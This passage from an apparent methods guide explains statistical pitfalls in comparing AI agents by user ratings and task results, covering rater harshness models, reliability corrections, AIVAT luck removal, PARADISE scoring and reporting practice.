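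Sometimes the analyst wants to know whether users prefer A for reasons other than its results, such as its manner. Adjusting for the outcome can give a misleading answer, even in a randomised study. Suppose that half of each agent's users are novices. Novices succeed 65% of the time with A and 45% with B, while experienced users succeed 95% of the time with A and 75% with B. Novices then account for 88% of A's failures and 69% of B's. If novices also rate every agent one point higher than experienced users do, users who fail will rate A 0.19 points higher than B on average, even if the two agents have the same manner. Comparing ratings collected before anyone knows the outcome avoids this problem.

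An evaluator who leaves out users who gave up halfway can bias the comparison between agents, because a worse agent may cause more people to give up. Professional researchers often make the same kind of mistake. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) reviewed 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals. In 35 of them, the researchers had adjusted for something that the experiment could have changed, or had dropped participants because of it. The resulting bias can be of any size and in either direction.

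Experience and task difficulty are safer to adjust for if researchers measure them before anyone uses the agent, as METR did with its developers' time forecasts. But early questions can change how people react to what follows, as Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) point out in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. A programming quiz, for example, might make users more critical of the agent's code. Giving the quiz a week earlier would probably reduce this effect.

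### Harsh and generous users

Some users give every agent high marks, which matters when people use both agents but not equally often. Suppose that harsh users give A 4 and B 3, while generous users give A 7 and B 6. Everyone rates A one point higher. But if harsh users provide eight of A's ten ratings and two of B's, the averages are

A: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 7 = 4.6

B: 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.4

A mixed-effects model corrects for this by estimating each user's leaning along with the difference between the agents:

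rating = baseline + effect of agent + user's leaning + effect of task + error

The model treats users' leanings toward high or low ratings as random draws from a population and estimates how widely they vary. This limits how much a few ratings can affect the estimate of a user's leaning. Suppose that leanings vary as much as the random error in individual ratings, and that a user's ratings average 1.5 points below what the model would predict without the user's leaning. If the user has rated two sessions, the model estimates a leaning of −1.0, because some of the shortfall is probably chance. After 20 sessions, it estimates −1.4.

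The model can separate a user's harshness from the agent's effect only if some users have rated more than one agent. If each person uses a single agent, a low rating could come from a harsh user or a poor agent, and the analyst has to rely on random assignment to balance harsh and lenient users across agents.

Even then, the model is useful when people rate many sessions. A thousand ratings from 100 users who each rated one agent ten times are not a thousand independent opinions. If two ratings by the same user have a correlation of 0.3, they are worth about

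1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 270

independent ratings, and an analyst who ignores this will report a margin of error about half as wide as it should be. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found the same kind of overconfidence in tests that did not track raters' behaviour across items. With tracking, p-values rose, and for one measure the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 in one dataset.

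Raters do not always differ much in how harshly they score. In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (2025), three raters scored each attribute of AI-written code without knowing which model had produced it, and the differences in harshness were negligible. This may be because they followed a written scoring guide, which ordinary users do not have.

Users may also differ in what they reward. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) used models that let the weight given to a paper's characteristics vary by judge. A model of user ratings can let the difference between two agents vary by user. If experts prefer one Hanabi partner and novices have no preference, the average describes neither group, so the analyst should report how much preferences vary.

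*Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) compared written advice about diabetes using a mixed-effects model with separate terms for the patient case and the rater. Some versions of the model also adjusted for word count. Who wrote the advice affects its length, so those versions cannot show which source's advice raters preferred overall. They come closer to showing which source raters would prefer if both wrote equally long answers, though they have the same weakness as adjusting for the outcome.

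All of these models treat the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 6 to 7, although users may be much more reluctant to give the top mark. The many-facet Rasch model, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends for human scoring of test answers, drops this assumption. Applied to agents, it would be

log(chance of a 6 / chance of a 5) = agent's quality − task difficulty − user's harshness − threshold for a 6

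with a separate threshold for each step. If the other terms add up to 0.8, a user with a harshness of 0.5 is 1.3 times as likely to give a 6 as a 5, while one with a harshness of −0.5 is 3.7 times as likely. Harshness can also drift over time, so a study that lasts months should check for that.

### Why ratings and results may correlate weakly

Analysts often correlate ratings with results to find out whether users notice good performance. Noise in either measure weakens the correlation. A measure's reliability is the share of its variation that is not noise, and if the noise in the two measures is unrelated,

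observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of results)

Suppose that the true correlation is 0.6, the reliability of a single rating is 0.5 and the reliability of the score in a single card game is 0.3. The observed correlation will be

0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.3) = 0.23

A reliability of 0.5 is realistic. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), individual people's ratings of AI-written interpretations had reliabilities between 0.49 and 0.55.

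Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities recovers the true correlation, if the reliabilities are right. If the analyst underestimates them as 0.3 and 0.2, the corrected correlation is about 0.95 instead of 0.6. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this problem with short questionnaires, whose low reliability estimates made the corrected correlations too high. A halo effect can cause the opposite error. It makes the items in a questionnaire correlate more strongly with each other, which raises Cronbach's alpha, and an analyst who uses that figure will correct too little.

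Correcting the correlation for noise in the ratings removes only the effect of random errors, not of consistent ones such as users mistaking charm for competence. A manager who has only one user's rating still has to act on that noisy rating, whatever the corrected correlation is.

The reliability of ratings limits how well any measure can agree with them. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) tested AI judges against 4,501 workers' ratings of AI responses to workplace tasks. Occupation averages in the test set had an estimated reliability of only 0.093. Even a judge whose scores matched the true averages would have an expected correlation of no more than about √0.093 = 0.30 with the observed averages.

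### Sessions and agents

Ratings can correlate weakly with results across sessions and still rank the agents correctly, as the earlier example of five Hanabi agents showed, because averaging removes noise. If a fraction *r* of the variation between single sessions comes from differences between agents, the reliability of an agent's average over *n* sessions is

*n* × *r* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Suppose agents account for 3% of the variation in ratings and 5% of the variation in results, their true average ratings and results correlate at 0.9, and luck in a session does not affect its rating. The correlation across single sessions is 0.9 × √(0.03 × 0.05) = 0.03. With 200 sessions per agent, the reliability is 0.86 for average ratings and 0.91 for average results, and the correlation between these averages rises to about 0.8.

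Ratings can also rank agents wrongly even when they correlate strongly with outcomes across sessions. Agents A and B from the earlier example have success rates of 80% and 60%. If B is so charming that users rate it 7 after a success and 4 after a failure, its average rating is now 5.8, compared with 5.4 for A. With equal numbers of sessions for each agent, the correlation between ratings and outcomes is still 0.93. Nearly all of that correlation arises because users give each agent a higher rating when it succeeds than when it fails.

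Sauro and Lewis (2009), in *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, show how much the level of analysis matters. They collected data from 90 usability tests of products such as printers and accounting software. Users' satisfaction after each task had an average correlation of 0.42 with whether they had completed it. When the researchers first averaged the users' results for each task, the correlation was 0.68. Ratings of the whole product at the end of the test had a correlation of 0.24 with completion.

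Much of the 0.68 correlation could come from differences between tasks, because hard tasks lower both completion and satisfaction whichever product people use. The correlation therefore does not show that ratings would rank products correctly. To test that for agents, an analyst would need to compare their average satisfaction and completion on the same tasks.

Most studies include too few agents to give a precise estimate of the correlation between average rating and average performance. With eight agents and an observed correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.9. Listing the differences in rating and in performance for each pair of agents, with margins of error, is more informative.

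### Removing luck from results

An agent's results depend partly on luck, such as the cards it draws. The simplest remedy is to give every agent the same luck. Suppose scores in a card game have a variance of 36, and half of it comes from the deck. If two agents play with different decks, the difference between their scores has a variance of 36 + 36 = 72. If they play with the same deck and it helps both equally, its effect cancels and the variance is 18 + 18 = 36, so researchers need half as many games for the same precision. To compare agents that book travel, researchers could give each one the same requests and a frozen copy of the booking site.

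People remember a deck they have already played, so a different person usually has to play it the second time, which reintroduces some of the noise. If very few decks or requests are used, they may also happen to suit one agent.

The other remedy is to estimate how much each piece of luck changed the result and subtract that amount. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) presents a method of this kind for games such as poker. Suppose that good and bad cards are equally likely, and that the evaluator estimates in advance that a player wins 6 chips on average with good cards and loses 4 with bad ones. The average over both is a win of 1 chip, so the evaluator subtracts 5 chips from the result after good cards and adds 5 after bad cards. If the agent wins 9 chips with good cards and loses 1 with bad cards, both results become a win of 4.

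The two corrections are equally likely and average zero, so they do not raise or lower the agent's average score in the long run. This is true even if the estimates are poor. If the evaluator had guessed 2 chips for good cards and 0 for bad ones, the corrections would be −1 and +1, which also average zero but remove less of the luck. The method is unbiased as long as the evaluator knows the probability of each chance event and fixes the estimates before seeing the results.

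AIVAT also corrects for luck in a player's own random choices, such as whether to bluff. This correction requires knowing how often the player makes each choice. AIVAT reduces noise further by considering other cards the player could have held. In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, it lowered the standard deviation of results by more than 68%, so a comparison needed about a tenth as many hands. An earlier method that corrected only for the cards lowered the standard deviation by about 18%.

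Needing fewer games matters when people have to play them. The poker agent Pluribus played 10,000 hands against professionals and lost an average of 70 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the game's two forced bets) per hand, with a standard error of 88. After its developers applied AIVAT, the estimate became a win of 48 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 25 (Kim and Sandholm, 2026, *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*).

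Kim and Sandholm also showed that an evaluator who chooses the estimates after seeing the results can reach opposite conclusions from the same data. Using the same 10,000 hands, they found estimates that "proved" each player was winning and others that "proved" the same player was losing, both with overwhelming statistical significance. They did not dispute the original result for Pluribus, but their finding is a good reason to settle any such analysis in advance.

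Most work with AI agents does not meet AIVAT's conditions, because nobody knows the exact probability that an airline will cancel a flight or that a user will reject good advice. Researchers do know the probabilities of events they control, such as the coin flips that cancelled flights in the travel-booking study. They can correct ratings in the same way. Suppose that an earlier study found that a cancellation lowers A's rating by 0.8 points, and that the coin cancels 13 of 20 flights in a new pilot study instead of the expected ten. Users' average rating of A is then too low by about

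0.8 × (13/20 − 1/2) = 0.12 points

Subtracting luck is safe because the agent has no effect on the coin. The agent does affect the outcome, so subtracting that is not safe. PULSE, the method for using unrated sessions, relies on a similar correction that should average to zero.

### What PARADISE measures

PARADISE, the method that Walker and colleagues proposed for dialogue agents, combines results and the user's experience in a single score:

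performance = α × *N*(κ) − Σ *w*ᵢ × *N*(*c*ᵢ)

Here κ measures task success, each *c*ᵢ is a penalty such as the number of corrections, and Σ adds up the weighted penalties. *N* converts each measure to standard deviations above or below its average. The weights α and *w*ᵢ come from a regression that predicts users' satisfaction.

For a train timetable agent, success means that the agent and the user correctly exchange details such as the departure city and time. κ corrects the share of correct details for the share that would be correct by chance:

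κ = (share correct − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

If 79.5% of the details are correct and 7.9% would be correct by chance, κ is (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) = 0.78. Correcting for chance makes it fairer to compare agents whose tasks differ in difficulty. However, κ treats all correct answers as equally good, so an agent that finds a slow train scores as well as one that finds an express.

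In Walker and colleagues' invented data, the regression gave success a weight of 0.40 and corrections a weight of 0.78. The more successful agent, A, was 0.24 standard deviations above average for success and 0.69 above average for corrections. B was equally far below average on both. Their scores are

A: 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 = −0.44

B: 0.40 × (−0.24) − 0.78 × (−0.69) = 0.44

PARADISE helps developers find out what users care about. Once they have fitted the weights, they can also predict satisfaction without asking every user, and see which part of a conversation is likely to cause trouble. But the method assumes that users' priorities are correct. If users don't notice wrong departure times, accuracy about times will get little weight, even if the errors make many people miss their trains. If users enjoy flattery and the analyst includes it as a measure, flattery will raise the agent's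 performance score.

Equal weights, as in Imai and colleagues' formula for quality and cost, would still put B first. A would rank first if the evaluator weighted success at least 2.8 times as heavily as avoiding corrections. The evaluator should report this break-even point so that readers can decide whether success matters that much.

The fitted weights may not transfer to another agent. In *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework*, Hajdinjak and Mihelič applied the method to two experiments on a weather information service, one with 76 users and one with 68. The formula explained 58% of the variation in satisfaction in one experiment and 26% in the other, and the formulas had no predictor in common. A person managed the conversation in one experiment and software did in the other, so users may have had good reason to care about different things. Still, a developer who used the first formula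 to judge the second system would have measured the wrong things.

Hajdinjak and Mihelič also question whether it makes sense to add up answers about speech quality, pace and ease of use into one satisfaction score. The 2021 review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* says developers now use PARADISE much less because modern chatbots are too complex for it.

### What to report

Studies should report performance and user experience separately, each with its own margin of error. Few do this. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers and found that 83% reported technical measures such as accuracy, 30% reported human-centred ones such as trust, and only 15% reported both. These figures are rough, because the review gives higher shares for academic papers and for industry papers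 than for all papers combined, which is impossible if every paper belongs to exactly one group.

A report should also say how many users and sessions it covers, how users got their agents, when they gave their ratings, what they knew by then, and which adjustments the researchers planned in advance. If an AI judge scored the work, the report should say whether anyone checked the judge's absolute scores as well as its rankings. All 33 judge versions that Lyu and Thompson tested ranked responses better than chance, but the share of responses each version judged acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, while workers accepted 61.1%.

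Averages alone do not show where ratings and performance disagree. A simple table of sessions does, as in this invented example for one travel agent:

| | Rated 6 or 7 | Rated 5 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Booking met at least 8 of 10 requirements | 180 | 60 |
| Booking met fewer than 8 | 100 | 60 |

Users gave high ratings to 75% of the good bookings and 62.5% of the poor ones, so the ratings contain some information about performance. The 100 poor bookings with high ratings may include some where users missed mistakes, or where the plan suited them for reasons not on the checklist. The low ratings for 60 good bookings may reflect slow service, a cold manner or an unlucky cancellation.

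Reading the transcripts can help separate these explanations. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* did this for the cases where people and an AI judge disagreed most. Some disagreements will be noise, so evaluators should also read a random sample of sessions where the rating and the score agree. The readers should not know which group a transcript came from. If they find missed mistakes or brusque replies equally often in both groups, these probably do not explain the disagreement.
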